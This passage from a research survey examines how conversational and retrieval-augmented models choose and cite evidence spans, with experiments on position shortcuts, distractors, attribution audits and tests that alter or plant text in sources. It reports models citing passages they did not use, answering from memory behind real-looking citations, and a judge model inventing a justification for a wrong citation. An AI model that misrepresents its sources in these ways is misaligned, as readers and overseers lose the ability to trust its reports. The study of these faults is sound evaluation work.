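where p is the main model's probability for each position, b is the position-only predictor's score and g is a learned weight. Since b already accounts for what position can predict, the main model has to learn from the words to reduce its loss further. At test time, Ko and colleagues used p alone, and F1 rose to 81.6. On the full SQuAD training set, the method made almost no difference.

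Models that search for documents can also learn a bias toward evidence in certain positions. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares search models trained on evidence from different parts of a passage. When these models supplied passages to a question-answering system, its accuracy depended on where the evidence was. Training on evenly spread evidence reduced that dependence by 77–84% compared with the worst of the models trained on unevenly spread evidence.

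### Why conversation invites a shortcut

In a conversation, the position of the last answer is a strong clue to where the next one is. Suppose the father asks how long his daughter's passport will last, whether he can renew it after that, and what he should do when it runs out. The gold spans are the three sentences of the passport passage, in order. A rule that doesn't use the question and always picks the sentence after the previous gold span gets the last two turns right.

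| Question | Gold span | Rule's choice | Rule's choice if each sentence appears twice in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I renew it after that? | Second sentence | Second sentence | First sentence again |
| What do I do when it runs out? | Third sentence | Third sentence | Second sentence again |

On the ordinary page, the rule scores 100 on both exact match (EM) and token F1 for these turns. Repeating each sentence wouldn't change a reader's answers, but it makes the rule select the duplicate of the previous answer. Its F1 falls to 12.5 on the question about renewal and to zero on the last one. The rule would also fail on the ordinary page if the father skipped the question about renewal.

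QuAC, the student-and-teacher dataset, suits this rule well. Choi and colleagues found that early questions mostly had answers near the start of the section and later ones near the end, even though the students couldn't see the text. About 11% of a sample of questions asked for something else of the same kind, which the next sentence often answers well. The articles are mostly about people, so "he" usually refers to the same person throughout, and a model seldom has to work out whom a question is about.

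Choi and colleagues tested a baseline that used only the position of the previous answer. It scored 31.8 F1, compared with 15.7 for a random sentence and 80.8 for people. They reasonably concluded that position alone wasn't enough to solve the task. But their best model gained 8.8 points from seeing the last two turns, and that input included markers on the previous answers in the passage. The gain could have come from understanding the conversation or from knowing where those answers were.

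### What the QuAC and CoQA models relied on

*An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* (Chiang, Ye and Chen, 2019) separated the two explanations by training models with the full conversation, with only the positions of previous answers, and with no conversation. The position-only version removed the earlier questions and blanked out the previous answers in the passage. Every model still had the current question and the rest of the passage. FlowQA and SDNet are models designed for conversational questions, and the scores are F1.

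| Dataset and model | Full conversation | Positions only | No conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, FlowQA | 64.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| QuAC, BERT | 63.6 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| CoQA, FlowQA | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.4 |
| CoQA, SDNet | 76.4 | 74.0 | 68.3 |

On QuAC, positions alone improved the score about four-fifths as much as the whole conversation did. A model can therefore score competitively on a conversational benchmark without being given anything that was said earlier.

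This doesn't show that the models trained on full conversations used the shortcut. To test this, Chiang and colleagues repeated each answer sentence in the passage, as in the last column of the passport table, and told the models only the position of the original copy. On QuAC, FlowQA's F1 fell from 64.4 to 53.3 and BERT's from 63.6 to 55.3, roughly what they scored with no conversation. Choosing the duplicate of the right sentence would not have lowered F1, which compares words, so the models were choosing the wrong text. The unusual repetition explains little of the fall, because models trained without position information lost only 2.4 and 1.5 points.

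The attack lowered scores the most on questions that followed up on the previous one, where understanding the conversation ought to help most. FlowQA lost 14.6 points on these questions and 7.2 on the others, while BERT lost 11.0 and 5.5.

Another test suggests that FlowQA relied on position more than BERT did. Chiang and colleagues took the models trained on full QuAC conversations and removed one kind of information at test time. FlowQA lost 16.3 points without the positions of previous answers but only 3.9 without their text. BERT lost 8.7 without the positions and 11.0 without the text, so it was evidently using more than position. But it scored only 52.6 without the text, while the BERT model trained on positions alone scored 62.2 with even less information. Some of the loss may therefore come from the model not having been trained on blanked-out text, which is a general problem with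 removing information only at test time.

Models depended less on position information on CoQA, where FlowQA scored 76.9 with it and 76.7 without it. CoQA's answers are short, and a model can often find them in a single sentence without following the passage. When Chiang and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each passage, two models trained without position information still scored 71.7 and 70.1, a loss of about five points each.

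They didn't test doc2dial, where spans were chosen partly at random, which should weaken the next-sentence pattern. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) later studied several ways to represent the conversation and found that high benchmark scores did not necessarily carry over to other settings, such as new subjects or less training data.

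### Distractors and reordering with current models

Newer versions of these tests use large language models and sets of retrieved documents. Most score the final answer, so they provide only indirect evidence of how a model selects a span.

Distracting text is still a problem. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that highly distracting passages can make answers worse even when a relevant document is present. In a test on medical exam questions described in *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one retrieved document cut a model's accuracy from 35.1% to 22.8% if the new version conflicted with the answer, and to 24.6% if it was adversarial. A careful person might hesitate between conflicting documents too, so this test is less clean than Jia and Liang's. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), where a filter removed any distractor that contained the answer, a disproportionate share of the drop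 in performance came with the first 10% of hard distractors. Removing most of the misleading passages may therefore help less than one would hope.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten search results for over 60% of queries. The order of the results made little difference overall, because a model overlooks distractors as well as evidence in the positions it neglects. Arranging passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

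The effect of order has become small in the strongest models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one useful document at five different positions among 20. In English, the gap in exact match between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier work found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. With 500 questions at each position, a gap of two points could be chance. Some larger gaps remain in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Scores varied less across positions for models that reason at length before answering. But the other 19 documents were chosen at random, which makes the useful one easier to spot than it would be among real search results.

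### Position effects in citing

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of constructed product reviews. When the reviews differed only in their order, the models almost always cited the one listed first. But they also cited an on-topic review over an off-topic one almost every time, after allowing for order. The models were evidently reading the reviews, and used order to choose between equally good ones. This order effect matters much less to a reader checking a reply than to a company that wants to be cited. (The researchers work for Sprinklr, which has piloted their advice on getting cited.)

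*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested a GPT-5.4 agent on real search results. The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a results list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Selvam and Ghosh then swapped the positions of paired documents that supported the same fact and had the model write the answer again, with everything else unchanged. The higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 points in the main experiment, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and by 0.0 points in a separate set of 56 pairs. Much of the original 42-point gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first. This could also explain some of the skew that Yeginbergen and colleagues saw on BioASQ, where models cited only the first two of five documents 81.8% of the time.

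Presentation had a clearer effect. When Selvam and Ghosh gave the model a document's facts under headings and in lists or tables instead of plain paragraphs, the document received about half a citation more per answer. They also had the model write some answers again from the same input, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed. A test that compares one answer before a change with one after it will therefore show many effects that are only noise.

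People tend to follow the order of their sources too. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation between document order and citation order of 0.39 for human writers and 0.29 for language models. Some influence of order therefore doesn't prove that a writer hasn't read the sources.

There is less evidence for conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) had models revise a summary as new documents arrived at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for those from turns 2 and 3. The models cited documents from the first and last turns more often than those from the middle. Like the 42-point gap in CITECHOICE, these are raw shares, so differences between the documents may explain part of them. None of these newer studies repeats the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, so they don't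 show whether current models still rely on the position of the previous answer when they choose a span.

### A well-chosen span and an unrelated reply

These tests measure only how the selector chose the span. A selector could pass all of them even if the model that writes the reply answers from parametric memory.

A selector can also fail the tests even when the reply is well grounded. In a cascade, a selector that always picks the next sentence in the document will often pick the right one, and the component that writes the reply may then base the whole reply on that sentence.

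## Audits of whether the span supports the reply

Exact match and token F1 are calculated without the reply. To find out whether a span supports the reply, a person or a program has to read both and decide whether the span establishes the reply's claims.

### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard that several later audits use. Under this standard, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would agree that, according to the source, the statement is true. A conversational reply often has to be expanded into a full statement before it can be tested. If the father asks how long the passport will last and the agent replies "Five years", the statement to test is "A passport issued to this nine-year-old will be valid for five years." The first sentence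 of the passport passage supports this statement, since nine is under 16.

The annotators first read the conversation and the reply without the source and said whether they understood the reply. If they did, they then saw the source and said whether it supported every detail in the reply. Hiding the source at first kept annotators from using it to guess what an unclear reply meant.

On two conversational datasets, pairs of trained annotators agreed 88% and 89% of the time on whether the passage supported the reply. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 and 0.76. The annotators agreed less often (78%, with an alpha of 0.54) with two of the researchers, who discussed 50 examples at their own pace. The researchers tended to be stricter. For example, they rejected a reply about "John Mayer" that the annotators had accepted, because the passage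 said only "Mayer".

A reply can be supported by its span and still not answer the question. When asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, one model listed the bands that led it, and the annotators correctly marked this as attributable. Replies can also be right without support. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, a study of medical research assessments, an automatic check found support in the documents for only about 60–65% of the models' judgements, and some of the unsupported ones agreed with human assessors.

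Human annotation is slow, so many audits automate the check. An entailment model takes the span and the reply and estimates whether the reply follows from the span. It needs the expanded version of the reply, because "No, you can't" has no clear meaning without the father's question. A prompted language model can also take the conversation as input, but it costs more to run. *Med-V1* (2026) offers a small language model as a cheaper alternative for checking biomedical claims. Neither human annotation nor these automated checks show whether the agent used the span.

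### Gold replies without support

Human-written replies in dialogue datasets often contain content that the source passage doesn't support. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 training replies from each of three datasets with the passages the writers were shown. The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from Topical-Chat. Less expert annotators then judged 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and put the rate at 74.4%.

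About half of the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia included something personal, such as an opinion or experience. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, one person says they love Kentucky, and the other replies that their parents are from there and that they have visited a few times. The passage gives only Kentucky's location. Such replies are normal between people, but an agent that learns to talk this way will claim to have relatives and experiences that it doesn't have.

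A model that reproduced every gold passage and gold reply in Wizard of Wikipedia would get full marks on both, but around six in ten of its replies would still say something that the passage didn't support. Training it to match the gold replies more closely would not help, because the unsupported statements are in those replies.

The two studies differ on whether models make the problem worse. Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 81.2% of the replies from a GPT-2 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and concluded that models amplify the problem. But when Rashkin and colleagues tested replies to questions in the same dataset, 15.6% of the human replies were attributable, compared with 39.8% of those from an ordinary T5 model. The samples and models were different, so either pattern could be real, but amplification doesn't seem inevitable.

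Training a model specifically to stay close to the passage reduces unsupported content. In the study by Dziri and colleagues, one such model, CTRL, cut the share of replies with unsupported content to 36%. However, another 42% of its replies were supported but didn't fit the conversation, often because the model had copied out much of the passage.

The problem is probably much smaller in doc2dial, where writers composed each turn around a span and had no reason to add personal details, but neither study tested that dataset. The closest comparison is QReCC, a set of conversational questions that draws partly on QuAC. Rashkin and colleagues found 87.8% of the human replies in QReCC attributable. The failures there were less obvious. For example, one answer said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*, but the passage didn't give the year.

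### One claim, four checks

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models support their own claims with quotations. They gave 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes to 14 models, along with relevant sections from four American clinical guidelines. Another model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. All the models received the same sections, so differences in search can't explain the results. The researchers asked for two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim.

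In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. A sentence like this went through four checks:

1. Software removed the quotations and split the answer into sentences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, kept the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim, as this one does.
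2. A program checked that a citation followed the claim.
3. The program searched the cited section for the quotation, allowing for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. DeepSeek V4 Flash read the question, the claim and the quotation, and judged whether the quotation supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

The aspirin claim failed the last check. Its quotation gives the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention 12 weeks, so the judge called the claim partially supported.

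Opus 5 attached a real quotation to 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The table gives the results for Opus 5 and five other models as percentages of each model's claims. The third column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence, and the last column comes from a second test with a different prompt.

| Model | Real quotation | Fully supported | With evidence found by search | Fully supported, revised prompt |
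|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 would score equally well on a verbatim check, although GPT-5.4 had twice the share of fully supported claims. Haiku 4.5 often gave no citation or changed the wording of its quotations.

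Opus 5's quotations were almost always relevant. Of the 401 claims that their quotations didn't fully support, 347 added a detail that the quotation didn't mention, like the 12 weeks. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger, such as by turning "may consider" into "should".

### Why the quotations fell short

Much of the missing evidence was in the sections that Opus 5 had been given. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for passages that would complete the support for Opus 5's claims, and it found them for 316 claims. Counting these as supported raises the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. This suggests that most of the claims agreed with the guidelines and that Opus 5 had quoted too little of the relevant text. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because software checked that the passages existed but no second judge checked that they were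 sufficient. Finding a passage afterwards also does not show that Opus 5 had relied on it.

Opus 5 quoted more text per claim than GPT-5.4 (about 285 characters against about 260), but its claims were also longer (242 characters against 197), and a longer claim usually has more details to support. If a quotation had a 90% chance of covering each detail independently, it would fully support 90% of claims with one detail but only 59% of claims with five. Length can't fully explain Opus 5's lower rate of full support, because among claims of under 25 words that had a real quotation, the judge found full support for 59% of Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

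The prompt was also part of the problem, because it asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, quotations became about 27% longer on average. The share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. This change is easy to make, but it would still leave almost half of Opus 5's claims without full support.

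### How far to trust the 37.1%

Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 70 pairs of claims and quotations themselves, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91% and 89% of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other. In every disagreement, the researcher rated the support higher than the judge did. Of the 30 pairs that the judge had rated partially supported, one researcher considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. If the same proportion held for Opus 5, its rate would be about 45–47% instead of 37%. This estimate is rough and comes from a small sample, but it suggests that the published figure is a little too low.

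The 37.1% was also the lowest of three runs. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the others, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%.

Changing the judge made a larger difference for some models. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims with real quotations, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 73.5% as fully supported, GPT-5 mini 67.6% and Grok 4.3 53.6%. All three judges scored Opus 5 far below GPT-5.4, so that comparison is much more reliable than any single percentage.

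The strict standard accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two models. If partial support is enough, 97.7% of Opus 5's claims and 98.3% of GPT-5.4's pass. The strict standard is the right one when a quotation is meant to save the reader from opening the guideline, as the aspirin quotation was. A nurse can use that quotation to confirm the drug, the dose and the reason, but she would have to look up the starting date and may not notice that it is missing. Counting the quotation as a failure seems unfair if she is going to open the guideline anyway.

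### Judges that accept the right topic

A judge can also be too lenient, especially when the cited text is about the right subject. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this on citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. Each model read a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the cited text, and said whether the text supported the point. Verma had altered some citations by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number within the same case.

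The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the substitutions from unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. GPT-5.4, even with extended reasoning, missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

In one example, the paragraph quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, and the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, though the page contains nothing about it. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined included an invented justification like this. A person who read only the judge's explanation would probably have believed it.

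A simple verbatim check for quoted words would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a point that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. It makes sense to run this check before asking a model whether the page supports the point.

When told to check the specific page, the models caught more wrong citations but also rejected more valid ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 73.2% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59.8%, while its false alarms on valid citations rose from 13.1% to 19.5%. Some of the apparent misses may be correct judgments, because a different page of the same case can also support the point. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

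A judge with these error rates could still produce a plausible overall rate of unsupported citations. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page and that GPT-5.4, with reasoning and the original prompt, judges all 1,000. It would flag about 120 of the bad citations and 105 of the good ones. The total of about 225 would be close to the true 200, even though nearly half of the flags were wrong and about 80 bad citations had passed.

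Other tests have been more encouraging. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes Alvessa, which uses a model to check its answers against the evidence it has collected. When another model planted errors in the answers, the checker caught every contradiction and 92.3% of the overstatements. One likely reason for the better result is that the planted errors made the statements false. In Verma's test, the legal point was usually still true and only the page was wrong, so a judge that relied on whether the point sounded right would accept it.

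Span selection produces errors of Verma's kind. If an agent correctly says that the father can't renew the passport but highlights the sentence about five years, the reply is true and the span is on the right topic, but the span doesn't support the reply. All the sentences on a page about passports share a topic, so a judge that accepts any span on the right topic would miss many such errors. A short span should be easier to judge than a page of a court opinion, which may be part of why Zhang and colleagues found such good agreement with their judge.

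### Assistants in public use

Audits of deployed assistants have mostly checked replies against whole web pages, which is more lenient than checking them against spans. Suppose the agent tells the father, "Her passport will last five years. You can't renew it," and cites the passport page after each sentence. The page supports both sentences, but if each citation pointed only to the page's sentence about five years, the second would fail the check.

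Auditors usually report two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. In the example, citing the page gives a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/2, but citing only that one sentence lowers them to 1/3 and 1/2.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people apply these measures to four services that answered questions with links to web pages. Across 1,450 queries in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat lowered the average recall by supporting only 11.1% of its sentences, while the other three services averaged 65%. The services did not identify the supporting spans, so the annotators had to copy out the smallest set of sentences on each page that supported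 the claim. Each response took them about four minutes.

The services with the highest precision tended to give the answers that people found least useful. Four services are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible, because a reply that copies its sources can be fully supported without answering the question. Bing Chat, which had the best precision and stayed closest to the wording of its sources, did this when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. It copied sentences about biological evolution. CTRL had the same fault in social chat. The four services have changed a great deal since 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

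In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an automatic audit called SourceCheckup and ran it on seven models' answers to medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

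*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first version of the study, describes how GPT-4 split each response into single statements and compared each statement with the full text of every source the response cited. A statement counted as supported if any of those sources supported it, even one the model had attached to a different statement. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs. In that version, models without web access gave working web addresses only 40–70% of the time, which helps to explain the worst results.

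SourceCheckup found support for about 70% of GPT-4o's statements, while Zhang and colleagues found full support for 37.1% of Opus 5's claims. These figures don't show that GPT-4o was better at citing, because the tests differed. SourceCheckup checked shorter statements and accepted support from anywhere on any cited page, whereas Opus 5 had to support whole sentences with the exact words it quoted. SourceCheckup would have checked the 12 weeks in the aspirin claim as a separate statement, using the whole guideline.

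A more recent audit, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), also splits responses into small units and checks them against the cited sources. It adds a check of whether each supporting source is credible, because an unreliable page can fully support a false claim.

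## Experiments on whether the model used the span

An agent that answers from memory can still pass a check that the span supports its reply. To test whether the model used the span, researchers therefore have to change something, usually the text the model reads, and run the model again.

Wallat and colleagues set out what such an experiment should look for. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

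1. The cited document was among those the model received.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

A developer can look up the first, and an audit can settle the second. They doubted that any single test would be enough for the third, so they listed two conditions a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should either say something different or reach the same statement from another source, such as memory. If someone adds irrelevant text, the model should keep its citation as long as its answer stays the same.

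If an experimenter changes the 5 on the page to a 3 and the agent still answers "five years", the result doesn't prove that the agent ignored the original page. The agent may never have used the page, or it may have used the original but fallen back on memory when the edited version looked wrong.

### Removing the evidence

An older approach is to delete the evidence. *ERASER*, the 2019 benchmark for passages that models give as reasons, proposed two measures based on deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let x be the whole input, r the passage offered as the reason, and m(x) the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads x. In the notation of *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), slightly simplified,

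comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the answer became much less likely without the passage. Low sufficiency is also good, despite its name, because it means the answer stayed about as likely when the model read only the passage.

The table shows both measures for two imaginary agents that answer "five years" and point to the first sentence of the passport passage. The probabilities are invented.

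| Agent | Whole page | Without the span | Span alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the page | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Relies on memory | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The agent that relies on memory has the better sufficiency score, since it would say "five years" after reading almost anything. Sufficiency is therefore no evidence that an agent used the span unless comprehensiveness is also high. Removal measures can conflict in other ways too. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that do best on a related test, which counts how many important words must be removed to flip the decision, can do worst on sufficiency.

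Comprehensiveness can also mislead when a document repeats information. If the passport page gives the five-year rule in a summary and again further down, deleting either copy may not change the reply, and the test would wrongly suggest that the agent used neither. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B, using 51 questions for which the model had at least two relevant passages. In 13.7% of them, the answer survived the loss of either passage but not the loss of both. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), replacing a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed models' choice of legal holding at most 21.7% of the time, possibly for a similar reason, since the rest of the excerpt stayed in place.

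One remedy is to delete many combinations of passages. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, which *AttriBoT* (2024) describes step by step. The method splits the input into parts, such as sentences, and makes a series of copies with a random selection of parts missing. For each copy it records the probability p that the model gives to its original statement. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

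log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it was missing, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the part's score. The fitting procedure, Lasso regression, pushes most of the weights to zero, which suits a document where only a few sentences matter to any one claim. Some of the random copies lack both statements of the five-year rule, so each statement can receive some of the credit. The method needs between 32 and 256 runs of the model for every claim.

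*SelfCite* (2025) uses removal to choose better citations. For each candidate citation, the model computes how far the log probability of its sentence drops when the cited text is missing, and how well it holds up when only the cited text is left. The sum of the two is a reward:

reward = [log p(whole text) − log p(without the cited text)] + [log p(cited text alone) − log p(whole text)]

The terms for the whole text cancel, so the reward is how much likelier the sentence is given only the cited text than given everything except the cited text. Choosing the candidate with the highest reward helped raise F1 by up to 5.3 points over the previous best method on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of citation quality, without human labels. However, a citation can score well on such a benchmark even if the model didn't use the cited text to produce the answer.

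### Planting the answer's words elsewhere

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant text to a document would make a model cite it. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The team then took a phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrases were usually two to four tokens long. The phrase alone was not evidence for any claim, so if the model cited the altered document, it was presumably matching words.

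| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages exclude the 30–37% of reruns in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. For example, the 12% is 116 out of 936, and would be 9% if all 1,344 trials were counted.

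Wallat and colleagues wrote in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Jain and Vedam repeat this, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents it as the share of citations that are post-rationalised in current systems. The experiment did not measure that share. If someone adds the words "five years" to the end of a paragraph about passport photographs, and the agent then cites that paragraph in 57 of 100 trials, the result shows how easily stray words attract its citations. On the real page, without those words, the agent may have taken every answer from the sentence it cited.

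The planted document may not have replaced the right one. Command R+ could attach several citations to the same phrase, so in some trials it may have kept the original citation and added one to the planted document.

Khan and Bhuyan removed that possibility in their own planting experiment, on a much smaller model, by requiring exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

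This happened for 14.0% of claims on the same set of search questions that Wallat and colleagues used, and for 2.9% on a set based on ordinary web pages. The drop from 57% could come from the different model, the stricter citation format or the way each team picked its passages, and we can't separate these effects by comparing the two studies.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without planted words, which any test of this kind should include. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. With nothing planted, the rate was 100%, because they had selected only passages that the model already cited, so the 79–90% rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted citations. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the planted words had an effect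 of 11–20 percentage points.

The same study tested three search agents trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. If learning to find answers also taught a model to cite what it used, these agents should have resisted the planted words better. They did no better overall, although the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points.

### Changing a fact in the source

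Planting words shows what attracts a citation, but not where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the answer's source by changing a fact in the passages and seeing which version the model reported.

One question in the study asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model's answer mentioned that the film came out in 1977, a date also given in the retrieved passages. Software then replaced 1977 with 1952 throughout those passages, and the model answered the question again. If it had written 1952, the date would have come from the passages. It wrote 1977, named Jerry Reed as the actor and cited three passages, so the study counted the date as coming from memory. The test covers only the changed value, so the actor's name may well have come from the passages. When the same procedure changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, the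 model reported that Apple released it on June 29, 1967.

Abbas and colleagues ran this test on 800 questions with each of six small and medium-sized open models. They dropped any case where the value also appeared in the question, since the model could have copied it from there, and any case where the answer gave neither version. Among the remaining cases, the share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family the share rose with size, to 13.3% at 14 billion parameters, as might be expected because larger models remember more facts. But Llama's rate was nearly twice that of a Qwen model of about the same size.

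The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the values they gave from memory, about as often as they did to their other values, so a reader can't use a citation to tell whether a value came from memory.

How false the new date was made a large difference:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
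| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that does not adopt a film date changed by 150 years is arguably behaving well. Abbas and colleagues accept this and suggest that their measure is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest change, three years, comes closest to testing where the answer came from, because a reader would have no obvious reason to reject the altered date.

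Even then, the test can misjudge the original answer in either direction. A model may have read 1977 in the passage the first time, then rejected 1952 in the edited passage because it had memorized the correct year. Probably more often, a model answers from memory the first time and follows the edited passage the second time. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Because memory and the accurate passages gave the same answer for those claims, the experiment can't show that the model needed the text.

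In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model also gave the planted date together with the date from its training and a warning that the source looked wrong. For example, when the passage gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model repeated this and noted that the dates seemed unusually high. The test hadn't allowed for such replies, and the study counts them as drawn from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. For a user, such a reply is better than either of the outcomes the test was built to detect.

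### The dates left in the titles

In the first version of the experiment, the share of answers from memory was higher, at 18.7% instead of 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.3% instead of 15.7% for Llama. Abbas and colleagues found the reason when people labelled a sample of the answers without seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels disagreed on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of those disagreements had the same cause.

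The software had edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in every sentence, and a model that answered "2016" could have read the heading. The study had labelled such answers as coming from memory. The true value was still visible in a title or in the question in 31–95% of the cases with this label, depending on the condition. The final version edits titles as well.

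On a new sample, the majority of three annotators agreed with the corrected label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the label attributed the value to the passages and the annotators attributed it to memory, mostly because the model had objected to the planted value while reporting it. If the annotators were right, the published rates are somewhat too low.

### Why support checks can't find these cases

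Abbas and colleagues then tested whether any method could identify answers from memory without editing the passages and rerunning the model. They measured each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen answer from memory than to a randomly chosen answer from the passages. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

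| What the method measures | AUROC, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the prediction of the disputed value when the passages are added | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole answer | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| Largest drop from removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Necessity (the drop part of the SelfCite reward) | 0.59 |
| Support, judged by an entailment model | 0.51 |

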